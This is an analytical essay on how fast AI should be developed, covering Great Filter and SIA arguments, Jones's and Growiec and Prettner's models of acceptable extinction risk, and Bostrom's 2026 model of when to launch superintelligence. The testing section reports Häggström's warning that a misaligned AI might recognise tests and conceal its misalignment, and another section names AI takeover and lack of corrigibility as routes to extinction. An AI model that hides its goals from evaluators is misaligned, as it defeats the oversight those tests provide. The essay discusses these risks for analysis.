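Another argument for a late filter relies on our existence as well as the silence. *SIA doomsday* (Grace, 2010) uses the self-indication assumption (SIA), which gives more weight to possible worlds with more observers in one's own situation. Hanson's *Very Bad News* illustrates the argument with three possible worlds of three planets each. The filter comes before life in the first world, before intelligence in the second and before space settlement in the third.

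Suppose the filter lets through one planet in three. One planet reaches our stage in each of the first two worlds, and all three do in the third, where the filter comes late. If the worlds started out equally likely, SIA weights them 1 : 1 : 3, and the chance of a late filter rises from 33 to 60 percent. A real filter might let through only one planet in a billion. The world with the late filter would then get a billion times the weight of each of the others, enough to outweigh most doubts about how easily life begins.

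Philosophers disagree about whether to accept SIA, which would let someone become nearly certain that the universe is crowded without looking through a telescope. Supporters like it partly because it cancels the doomsday argument, which infers from our place in the order of human births that few people are still to come. Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), applied three principles, including SIA, at most one of which can be correct. All three implied that extinction is more likely than people otherwise think, but the self-sampling assumption gave different results for some values. Under that assumption, people reason as if they were a random member of some group of actual observers. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, SIA strongly favours a universe with other expanding civilisations, while self-sampling gives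 more weight to humanity being alone.

Even people who accept SIA can reject the conclusion. *SIA won't doom you* rejects Grace's argument, which its writer had earlier endorsed, because the argument ignores what we know about the age of the galaxy. Many civilisations could reach our stage at about the same time and have a good future, without any having had time to reach us. This doesn't remove the pessimism entirely, because, as Hanson and colleagues note, SIA also favours a higher ratio of quiet civilisations to loud ones, which lowers humanity's chance of becoming loud.

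*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* offers a different reply. Civilisations that survive could run enormous numbers of computer simulations of people like us. If simulated people count as observers in our situation, SIA favours worlds in which civilisations survive. This argument seems a poor basis for deciding how fast to build AI, because so much depends on which observers count.

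### Growth that cannot last

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) suggest in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* that the universe is silent because no civilisation can sustain exponential growth, so any that tried to fill the galaxy this way collapsed first. Energy use is one limit on such growth. According to Wilman and colleagues, if humanity's energy use kept growing by 2.6 percent a year, waste heat would start to warm the planet directly by 2250. Halving the growth rate would only postpone this to about 2470. Levelling off would avoid it, and they think a stable population several times today's could live well on the energy from solar panels covering less than 10 percent of the land.

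In 2022, Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett proposed a version in which speed matters more directly. A growing civilisation faces crises that it can escape only by innovating, and the crises come closer and closer together. Eventually one arrives before the innovation that would solve it, and the civilisation collapses. It can avoid this if it recognises the danger in time and puts stability ahead of growth.

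Both accounts are reasonable warnings about growing at today's rates forever. Explaining the silence requires a much stronger claim, because a civilisation can expand through space extremely slowly and still succeed. If it doubled its number of settled star systems every 27 million years, it would fill a galaxy of 100 billion stars in a billion years. The collapse of civilisations that grow by 2 percent a year doesn't explain why no civilisation has filled the galaxy at this slower rate.

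### Slow civilisations would have to fail too

Hanson suggested that a large filter ahead could justify extra care to avoid disasters, such as protecting ecosystems even if that substantially slowed economic growth. But a high total risk doesn't show that going slower would reduce it. The silence is evidence about how likely dead matter is to produce a civilisation that spreads to other stars, and astronomers have no sample of fast and slow civilisations to compare.

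The differences that matter for policy are also too small to affect what astronomers see. If slowing down AI raised humanity's chance of survival from 50 to 60 percent, the benefit would be enormous, but if every civilisation did the same, the number of survivors would rise by only a fifth, while the filter has to account for a factor of about 10²². Delays are just as hard to detect. Bostrom points out that a civilisation could collapse and recover a thousand times and still have arrived here hundreds of millions of years ago.

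A very strong late filter would, if anything, suggest that speed is not what decides survival. Nobody has observed this, but it can be inferred from simple arithmetic. Suppose that only one civilisation in a billion survives, and that 1 percent of civilisations develop slowly, taking millennia over what others do in decades. If a tenth of the slow ones survived, they alone would make up one in 1,000 of all civilisations, a million times the assumed survival rate. To fit that rate, at most one slow civilisation in ten million can survive. Slow civilisations might still survive more often than fast ones, but very few of either kind would survive.

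But there may be no slow civilisations. Competition could push every species to develop AI as fast as it can, and self-improving AI could then speed them all up in much the same way. Hanson's account of history supports the claim about competition. When imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, competing peoples elsewhere filled the gap. Garrett's 2024 argument also depends on AI developing faster than space travel on every planet.

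But speed can explain the silence only if nearly all civilisations develop fast. If a tenth of slow civilisations survived, slow civilisations could make up no more than one in 100 million of the total. In his 2025 paper, Garrett instead expects growth rates to vary widely across the galaxy, because biology, culture and AI design differ and some societies may deliberately limit development. If he is right, a filter strong enough to explain the silence must also stop nearly all cautious civilisations. Carl Shulman has similarly argued that if we adopt a plan for avoiding the filter, that is evidence the plan won't work, unless we are very unusual in adopting it.

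None of this is a reason to hurry. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) suggests that the filter may be the poor odds of surviving for long in a dangerous universe. That might favour civilisations that leave their home planets early, but the natural part of the danger builds up slowly. Wilman and colleagues cite an estimate that catastrophic supernovae and gamma-ray bursts strike Earth about once every billion years, so waiting 1,000 years would add only about a one-in-a-million risk from them. Dangers that people create could build up much faster, but they differ from one civilisation to another.

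A moderate danger, such as one that destroys half of all civilisations, could depend heavily on how fast they develop AI. But it would explain almost none of the silence, so the silence is hardly evidence for or against it.

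## How much extinction risk would faster growth be worth?

Economists can ask how much extinction risk would be worth accepting even if they don't know how dangerous fast AI is. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023 working paper; published in a journal in 2024) reduces the question to how many years, T, society should run an AI that raises consumption by g a year and carries an extinction hazard of δ a year. After T years, society turns the AI off, which ends the danger, and consumption stays at the level it has reached.

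### When to switch the AI off

After T years, consumption is c₀e^(gT) and the chance of having survived is e^(−δT). If u(c) is the utility of a year of life at consumption c, and death counts as zero, expected welfare is proportional to

e^(−δT) · u(c₀e^(gT))

Running the AI slightly longer adds utility at a rate of g·c·u′(c) and loses it at a rate of δ·u(c). Society should stop when the two are equal:

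u(c) / [u′(c)·c] = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, expressed in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption of $40,000.

Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. Then g/δ is 10, and society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six. How long that takes depends on γ, the curvature of utility.

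With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life rises only with the logarithm of consumption. For it to rise from 6 to 10, consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. With γ at 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when people are 57 percent richer, after 4.5 years, with an extinction risk of about 4 percent. With γ at 3, the AI runs for 2.4 years and the risk is about 2 percent.

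Jones calls the hazard rates "completely made up", and the answer is very sensitive to them. With a hazard rate of 2 percent a year, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should never switch the AI on. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that such work takes for granted that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people.

Logarithmic utility also implies, oddly, that society accepts a higher chance of extinction as the AI gets safer. Over the best running time T, the yearly hazards add up to δT = 1 − 6δ/g, so the accepted chance of extinction, 1 − e^(−δT), rises as the yearly hazard δ falls. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, society would run the AI for 940 years and accept a 61 percent chance of extinction. It is hard to see this pattern as a sensible guide to policy. With γ at 2, the accepted chance never exceeds about 5.4 percent,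 whatever the hazard.

People would also disagree about when to stop. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption, and would switch the AI on at any hazard below 4 percent a year. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, Jones adds that the entrepreneurs designing AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Everyone would face the same extinction risk, so whoever decides would impose their own tolerance on everyone else.

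### Trading lives for lives

In Jones's second model, society faces a one-off chance of extinction when it adopts the AI, instead of a yearly hazard. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite immediately, and mortality may also halve.

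With γ at 2, the world without AI is worth 325 in the model's units. Growth of 10 percent raises that value to 342, so the AI is worth adopting if the chance of extinction is below 1 − 325/342, or 4.9 percent. Even infinite consumption raises the value only to 350, because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. If AI also halves mortality, 10 percent growth raises the value to 458 and the acceptable risk to 29 percent.

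| γ | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones gives no figures for a γ of 1.5, which is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's central estimate, but the same formula yields about 10, 17 and 34 percent.

Longer lives account for most of the last column. With γ at 2, halving mortality would justify an extinction risk of about 26 percent even if growth stayed at 2 percent. People in the model discount the future by 2 percent a year, 1 percent from impatience and 1 percent because they might die. Halving mortality lowers the rate to 1.5 percent and makes the rest of their lives worth about a third more, so they would break even at a 25 percent chance of extinction. In lecture slides, Jones (2025) reasons that each person dies either from cancer or from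 AI, and that only the total risk matters.

This result assumes that mortality would never fall without AI. If ordinary medicine would also halve mortality, but 50 years later than AI would, the extinction risk worth taking for longer lives alone would drop from 25 to about 16 percent. If the delay were only 20 years, the risk would drop to about 8 percent.

The ceiling on utility is uncertain too. Houlden's forum post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension* relays Philip Trammell's point that an infinitely rich person can live better today than 1,000 years ago because there are more things to buy. New products may therefore raise the ceiling. If AI raised it by 10 percent, the acceptable risk with γ at 2 and no change in mortality would rise from 4.9 percent to about 14 percent.

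Giving more weight to future people can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2, when Jones discounts the future much less, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If mortality is also halved, the acceptable risk instead rises from 30 to 91 percent. This is because the model holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and with little discounting those extra people account for most of the total welfare. In another of Jones's examples, the same number of people are born each year, and doubling their lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50 percent.

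Houlden shows the same effect in the simple model. If the population grows while the AI runs, that growth offsets an equal amount of hazard. If both are 1 percent, society would never switch the AI off. A rule that adds up welfare this way also recommends betting the world on a coin toss whenever winning would slightly more than double total welfare, and repeating the bet after a win.

Jones's planner treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider the risk of extinction worse, which would call for lower limits on acceptable risk. Growiec and Prettner's *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) helps explain why. Births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction, so in a stable population only extinction risk remains in the social discount rate. Someone who mainly wants humanity to continue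 would have little reason to accept a 25 percent chance of extinction in exchange for longer lives.

### What would happen without the AI?

In Jones's simple model, consumption stops growing once the AI is off. If consumption instead grew by 2 percent a year without AI, people would still become 55 times richer in 200 years. Accepting the one-in-three chance of extinction would therefore make them that rich 160 years sooner. With γ at 2, accepting the 4 percent risk would raise consumption by 57 percent about 18 years sooner.

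Houlden adds this ordinary growth to the model and spreads the risk over time. With nearly logarithmic utility, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 to 15 years, which lowers the accepted risk from 31 to 14 percent. With γ = 2, the AI is no longer worth switching on, so the accepted risk falls from Jones's 4 percent to zero. Ordinary growth matters much less if the AI raises consumption by 30 percent a year.

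Houlden also considers a six-month pause to make the AI safer. In this version, the AI brings 30 percent growth and a hazard of 1 percent a year, which the pause cuts to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause raises welfare by up to 3.27 percent when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut. In the other cases, it lowers welfare because it delays the growth.

When Houlden let the planner choose the length of the pause, pausing was originally optimal only if the hazard fell quickly and either γ or the discount rate was low. In August 2025, Houlden reported that the code had stopped at local optima instead of finding the best pause overall, and that pausing is optimal in more cases once the code is corrected. An error like this can hide the value of a long pause, because the first few months may do more harm than good. The results also assume that waiting makes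 AI safer, which Houlden cautions would require investment in safety.

Ord (2024), in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, questions whether getting rich sooner is a benefit. He considers a burst of innovation that puts all forms of progress one year ahead of schedule. If humanity will end at a fixed date, such as when the sun burns out, it skips a year at today's quality of life and gains a year at the final, presumably much higher, quality. But if humanity will end because of something it eventually invents, the end also comes a year earlier. Humanity then has the same history minus one year, and total welfare is lower.

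Ord does not claim to know whether a fixed or a movable end date is more likely. If the final years would be ten times as good as the present ones, advancing progress by one year adds nine years' worth of today's welfare with a fixed end date and subtracts one year's worth with a movable one. Advancing progress is then good on average if the chance of a fixed date is above 10 percent. That threshold is low, but it depends on the final years being that good.

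Ord's pessimistic case corresponds to transition risk. If the danger is mostly state risk, going faster can lengthen humanity's future, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue. Discounting future welfare would also favour speed, but Ord objects that this sacrifices future people's welfare to benefit people today.

### When nobody can switch the AI off

Jones's first result also depends on being able to stop the AI. If the AI, once started, brings 10 percent annual growth and a 1 percent annual risk of extinction forever, then with logarithmic utility and a 2 percent discount rate, expected discounted utility is 311, compared with 350 for ordinary growth without AI. A society willing to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction from an AI it could stop should therefore refuse the same AI if it couldn't stop it.

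Refusing AI may also be risky. If the world without AI faces a 0.1 percent annual hazard, the rate in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, and AI would remove it, then with γ at 2 the acceptable one-off risk roughly doubles, from 4.9 to 10 percent. But Growiec and Prettner point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that AI could also increase this background hazard, for instance by designing pathogens. They expect the danger from AI itself to be several orders of magnitude larger than any background hazard it could remove.

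Their paper assumes that really explosive growth requires an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. Humanity could then die out at once if the AI's goals are misaligned. For example, an AI told to maximise consumption might leave out fresh water. Extinction could also come later if the AI started with good goals but was not corrigible, meaning that it would not correct its goals as circumstances changed. If the AI's arrival, a takeover, misalignment and, failing that, a lack of corrigibility each have even odds, the chance of extinction is 19 percent.

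In the main case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent and AI raises growth to 30 percent a year. Under these assumptions, society should build the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. If extinction were certain to follow eventually, the AI would be worth building only if people had at least 196 years before it happened. If the hazard kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, the AI would never be worth building.

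These limits are far stricter than Jones's, mostly because Growiec and Prettner place a much higher value on being alive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as they would need for life to be barely worth living. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Substituting Jones's value alone raises the limit from 0.28 to about 16 percent. His value is much closer to the one governments use, so the 0.28 percent limit seems too strict as an estimate of what people would accept for themselves.

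### Paying to make AI safer

If AI is coming anyway, society still has to decide how much to pay to reduce the danger. With logarithmic utility and the same growth and discount rates, Growiec and Prettner calculate that society should give up 87.5 percent of its consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. In an economy that grows by 30 percent a year, this delays each level of consumption by only about seven years, but most people could not live on an eighth of their present consumption while they waited.

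Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, gets smaller but still very large numbers without counting future generations. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than annual U.S. output per person, which is about $85,000. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent, though Jones does not claim this was the right amount.

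In the main case, there is a 1 percent extinction risk at the end of a decade. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. If people also value one future generation as large as the present population, the best level of spending rises to 29.5 percent of output a year.

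Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones ran ten million simulations with different values. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of output and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. It was zero in 33 percent, because the risk was too small or money did too little to reduce it. These shares depend on the ranges Jones chose for the inputs, so they aren't probabilities that spending is worthwhile.

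One percent of American output is close to $300 billion a year, while Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Given that gap, spending more looks justified even if Jones's model is badly wrong about the ideal amount. How much more depends on what the money can achieve. If spending a year's output would remove only 20 percent of the avoidable risk, the best annual spending falls from 15.8 to 7.2 percent of output. If it would remove 80 percent, the best spending also falls, to 12.5 percent, because a smaller sum then achieves most of the possible reduction in risk.

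## How long is it worth waiting for a safer launch?

In Jones's model, a planner decides how long to run an AI whose yearly risk is constant. If safety research makes a launch less dangerous over time, society also has to decide when to launch. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites a minimal model of this choice by Binder (2021), which compares the background hazard with the one-off risk of launching a superintelligence.

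### When to stop waiting

Suppose that a launch after T years fails with probability p₀·e^(−λT), and that failure kills everyone. Here p₀ is the risk of launching today and λ is the rate of safety progress. A background hazard, m, continues until the launch, and a successful launch ends it. The chance of getting through both the wait and the launch is

e^(−mT) · (1 − p₀·e^(−λT))

If p is the risk of launching at a given moment, waiting slightly longer lowers it at a rate of λp. But it also prolongs the background hazard, which costs m(1 − p), because only a launch that would have succeeded is worth living to see. The best moment to launch is when the two are equal, which happens when

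p = m/(m + λ)

Today's risk, p₀, affects how long it takes to reach this level but not the level itself.

If launching today carries a 20 percent risk and λ is 0.2 a year, the best wait depends on m. When m is a background existential hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is about 18 years, by which time the launch risk is 0.5 percent. When m is ordinary mortality of 2.5 percent a year, the best wait falls to about three years, with a launch risk of 11 percent.

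| Launch | Risk at launch | Chance that humanity survives | Chance that a person alive today survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| After 3 years | 11% | 89% | 83% |
| After 18 years | 0.5% | 98% | 63% |

Waiting 18 years rather than three raises humanity's chance by 9 percentage points and lowers the individual's by 20. Much of the ethical dispute about speed is over which m to use. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of existing people, so dying of cancer before the launch is as bad for someone as dying in it, and m includes ordinary mortality. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might exist later. On that view, new generations replace the people who die, so m is mainly the hazard to humanity as a whole.

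Slow safety progress widens the disagreement. If λ is 0.02 instead of 0.2, the best wait for humanity is about 72 years, while people who want to maximise their own chances do best by launching at once. If safety doesn't improve at all, humanity also does best by launching immediately, however dangerous the launch is. Like the earlier theorem about stagnation, this result depends on the background hazard never falling.

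A government that fears a devastating war might put m at 1 percent a year, and would then launch at a risk of almost 5 percent, nearly ten times the best level for humanity. A new safety technique could bring the risk below the government's limit but leave it well above the best level for humanity. The government would then launch sooner but at no greater risk, because in this model it would eventually have launched at almost 5 percent anyway. The technique would do harm only if a more cautious decision-maker would have taken over before that later launch.

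### What the 97 percent figure means

Bostrom's paper takes the person-affecting view and measures outcomes in years of life. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would provide rejuvenation medicine and hold everyone's mortality at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now raises life expectancy when

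(1 − x) · 1400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent.

This compares launching now with never launching, so it doesn't show that launching now is better than launching in five years. It also uses an average, which doesn't show how the years are distributed. Even if launching has a 96 percent chance of killing everybody immediately, it raises life expectancy from 40 to 56 years. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that calling a 97 percent risk "acceptable" on the basis of this model would be highly misleading.

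A commenter there pointed out that the calculation gives the same answer for a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as for the certain death of a random 97 percent of humanity, with the rest living 1,400 years. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the second case, because the survivors could rebuild, yet most people would find the killing monstrous. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology proceed, and that the lottery would produce extreme inequality between the survivors and the dead. Those are good reasons to treat the cases differently, but the model includes neither of them.

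The threshold is also much less robust than it looks. The paper's formulas give the following limits when safety never improves and the only choice is to launch now or never.

| Assumption | Highest risk at which launching now is better |
|---|---|
| Life expectancy rises to 1,400 years | 97% |
| It rises only to 60 years | 33% |
| 1,400 years, with future years discounted by 3 percent a year | 44% |
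| The same, and life after the launch is twice as good | 72% |
| The same, with mild risk aversion (0.26) | 61% |
| The same, with strong risk aversion (0.9) | 12% |

Discounting has such a large effect because most of the 1,400 years are far away. Discounted at 3 percent a year, they are worth about 33 years today, and an ordinary remaining life is worth about 18.

Risk aversion here means that extra years of life are worth less to somebody who already expects many. It is separate from Jones's γ, which applies to consumption. Bostrom uses 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. With that value, somebody would gamble their life to double their remaining (discounted) years only if the chance of winning was above 60 percent. With a value of 0.9, which Bostrom does not try, they would need a 93 percent chance. Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion does not radically change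 the overall results. But many people would probably refuse a 7 percent chance of dying today in exchange for a life twice as long, and their level of risk aversion does change the results a great deal.

### The best delay for people alive today

Bostrom next lets the launch risk fall by a fixed percentage each year and looks for the launch date that gives existing people the most expected years of life. If m₀ is mortality before the launch, m₁ mortality after a successful one and r the rate of safety progress, the best risk at launch is

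(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

This is almost the same as the formula in Binder's model. The table shows some of Bostrom's results without discounting. The last column, calculated from the formula, gives the risk at which it is best to stop waiting.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | 5% risk today | 20% today | 50% today | 95% today | Stop waiting at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years | 69% |
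| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 1.0% |

The table has 31.4 years where the paper mistakenly prints 14.3. A forum commenter who rebuilt the model found the error, and the formula also gives 31.4.

The longest delays are worthwhile when today's risk is high and safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. Very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary, while waiting on very slow progress is pointless for people who will die before it achieves much. If safety improves by only 1 percent a year, a launch that is more likely than not to kill everyone still maximises life expectancy, though the low limits in the bottom rows may reassure people who find the 97 percent figure alarming.

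Another commenter called the 1,400 years arbitrary. The formula doesn't support the commenter's claim that a million or a billion years would make an immediate launch best for all but extreme values. Even if successful superintelligence ended death altogether, m₁ would only fall from 0.07 percent to zero. With a risk of 20 percent today and safety progress of 10 percent a year, that would shorten the best delay from eight months to about five.

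The best delay depends far more on other assumptions. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, Bostrom's best delay is zero without discounting and 29 years with a 3 percent discount rate. With that discount rate, the best delay returns to zero if life after the launch is twice as good as now, and becomes 4.4 years if people are also mildly risk-averse. With a risk of 80 percent today and the same discount rate, it is 76 years if life after the launch is no better than now, 27 years if it is twice as good and less than three months if it is ten times as good. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, which seems wise.

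One of the assumptions considerably overstates how many people would die during a short wait. The model turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant mortality of 2.5 percent a year. Bostrom also notes that 170,000 people die every day, about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. The two rates differ because most people will die late in their remaining 40 years, not evenly throughout them. For a delay of a few years, the actual death rate is the relevant one. If we put 0.75 percent into Binder's formula, with the same 20 percent risk and λ of 0.2, the best wait for existing people rises from three years to about eight and a half, and the risk at launch falls from 11 to under 4 percent. The correct wait is slightly shorter, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages. Using 0.75 percent would also lengthen the eight-month delay in Bostrom's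 table to roughly ten years.

How long it is worth waiting also varies a lot between people. Given the same launch risk and safety progress, someone with a 10 percent chance of dying each year should want to launch now, because their limit is 33 percent. A healthy 20-year-old whose yearly chance of dying is 0.07 percent could wait about 20 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. This would change if years beyond about 70 added little to a life, but Bostrom rejects this because the usual miseries of old age would be gone. In a study the paper cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

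### Hurry, then pause

Safety progress may not be steady. Until a system capable enough to launch exists, researchers can only study weaker ones. Afterwards they can study the system itself and use it in their research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent a year for the five years after that, and 2 percent a year from then on. The cumulative reduction is 30 percent after 3.6 months, 48 percent after 1.3 years and 60 percent after 6.3 years.

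If the system already exists, the best pause in this scenario is 3.6 months for a risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years for a risk of 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years for a risk of 80 percent. Each of these pauses ends exactly when one of the assumed phases ends. So the recommended length depends mostly on how long Bostrom assumes fast progress will last, which nobody has measured. If the risk falls by 10 instead of 5 percent a year in the five-year phase, the best pause for a 50 percent risk rises from 1.3 to 4.1 years. Even after a pause of 1.3 years, a 50 percent risk would still be 26 percent.

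Bostrom then lets the decision-maker speed up development of the system as well. Suppose the system would normally arrive in ten years, the risk of launching today would be 20 percent, and safety improves by 5 percent a year until the system exists. The best plan for existing people, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system immediately, if that is possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. The launch then carries a risk of 10.5 percent. If nobody can speed up development, the best plan is to pause for 3.6 months after the ten years, and the risk is 8.3 percent. Hurrying therefore brings the benefits nine years closer but adds about two percentage points of risk.

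The same hurry improves humanity's chance of survival only if the background existential hazard is above about 0.26 percent a year, more than twice the figure that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use. The calculation includes the safety research lost by building the system sooner, but not any added danger from building it in a rush. The developer also has to be able to wait. Bostrom says that the leading developers are currently only a few months apart, so if one paused for 1.3 years, a rival might launch first. The paper also lists many ways a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

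Better medicine would make longer pauses worthwhile. If annual mortality fell to 0.07 percent before the launch, the best pause for a 50 percent risk would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years with a 3 percent discount rate, and to almost 15 years with a 1.5 percent rate. A foreseeable drop in mortality would be enough to justify a longer wait. Bostrom suggests that if people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, they might reasonably choose to launch in 50 years, since most of them could expect to live that long.

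One commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he acknowledges in the paper that it could change the answer considerably. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, and that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) faces formidable social obstacles even if the technology already works. AI short of superintelligence might speed up progress in longevity medicine, which Bostrom considers another reason to pause as late as possible. It is also a reason to use existing AI for research on ageing during a pause, whatever one thinks about how soon to launch.

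### Let the tests decide

In Bostrom's last model, unlike the earlier ones, the decision-maker doesn't know the risk at the start and treats seven possible levels between 1 and 99 percent as equally likely. Researchers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The best policy is then to decide when to launch based on the test results instead of setting a date in advance.

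Before any testing, the average risk is 50 percent. Passing one such test at that point would lower the estimate to about 20 percent, and failing it would raise the estimate to about 80. But a system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone would still pass four times out of five, so the tests are much better at catching very dangerous systems than at separating fairly dangerous ones from safe ones.

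With the phases described above, the launch under the best rule comes after 1.4 years on average if the system's initial risk was really 1 percent, and after 8.6 years if it was really 95 percent. Compared with the best fixed launch date, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to 5.05 years and lowers the average risk from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In the scenario with faster progress in the five-year phase, testing brings the average launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Existing people are better off in both cases, because good test results save them from waiting unnecessarily. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would use the same tests more cautiously.

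In the model, a more dangerous system is always more likely to fail a test, but a real one might behave well because it recognised the test. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its misalignment, and he sees growing evidence that current models are developing the situational awareness to do so. A pass would then be weak evidence of safety, and launching after several passes could be worse than a fixed delay. Bostrom adds that testing only helps if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

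### Counting everyone who might exist

Bostrom's best-known work on delay, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), reached a very different conclusion. It estimated how many people could live in our local supercluster, a region of about 10¹³ stars. If each star supported ten billion people, every second of delay in settling the region would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If advanced computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

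Bostrom argued that anyone who wants to maximise total welfare should put safety first whenever it conflicts with speed, despite this apparently overwhelming argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of what they could support, whereas extinction would waste all of it. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

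In Binder's model, this amounts to an extremely small m. If there is no background existential hazard and delay only loses one billionth of the future each year, the best wait is about 88 years, given a launch risk of 20 percent and a λ of 0.2. That is far less than millions of years because safety improves exponentially in the model, leaving almost no risk after a century. Real research might stall long before then. A background hazard of 0.1 percent a year reduces the best wait to 18 years, so on the impersonal view, other threats to humanity's survival, rather than the loss from settling the stars later, limit how long it is worth waiting.

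In 2003, Bostrom already wrote that someone who cared only about existing people should put more emphasis on speed, because they would need advanced technology soon to live long enough to enjoy it, so the 2026 paper is less of a reversal than it may seem. It works out this argument in detail and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work, which Bostrom says might never get done. The paper therefore shows how long a wait is best for people alive today if nothing else matters, not how long humanity should wait, all things considered.

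If existing people made a small sacrifice for future generations, they could wait much longer. One forum commenter took Bostrom's case of a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year. Launching after eight months gives existing people the highest life expectancy, 1,120 years. If they gave up a tenth of that, leaving about 1,000 years, they could wait 11 years, which would lower the launch risk from about 19 to about 6 percent. If they gave up half, every delay in the main table would be at least 28 years. Most people care at least a little about whether humanity continues, and near the best date for existing people, waiting an extra year barely reduces their life expectancy. These are strong reasons not to treat the short delays in the table as a guide to policy.

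### Who agreed to the operation?

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette. The patient is all of humanity. A surgeon normally needs the patient's consent, and Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent.

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) uses a different analogy. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to open. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Nobody sensible would agree. The example works partly because five minutes is so little to gain. A passenger who was dying on the way to hospital might accept the risk, but the other passengers could still refuse. Häggström concedes that requiring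 everyone on Earth to consent would amount to a ban, and instead asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

In the forum discussion, Jan Kulveit similarly objected that the surgery analogy leaves the decision to a utilitarian planner and ignores what the patient wants. People want, for example, their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the risks. He also predicted that the actual decision will probably come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so the useful question is how people can nudge it. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't explain why anyone would be entitled to act on it without asking the people affected.

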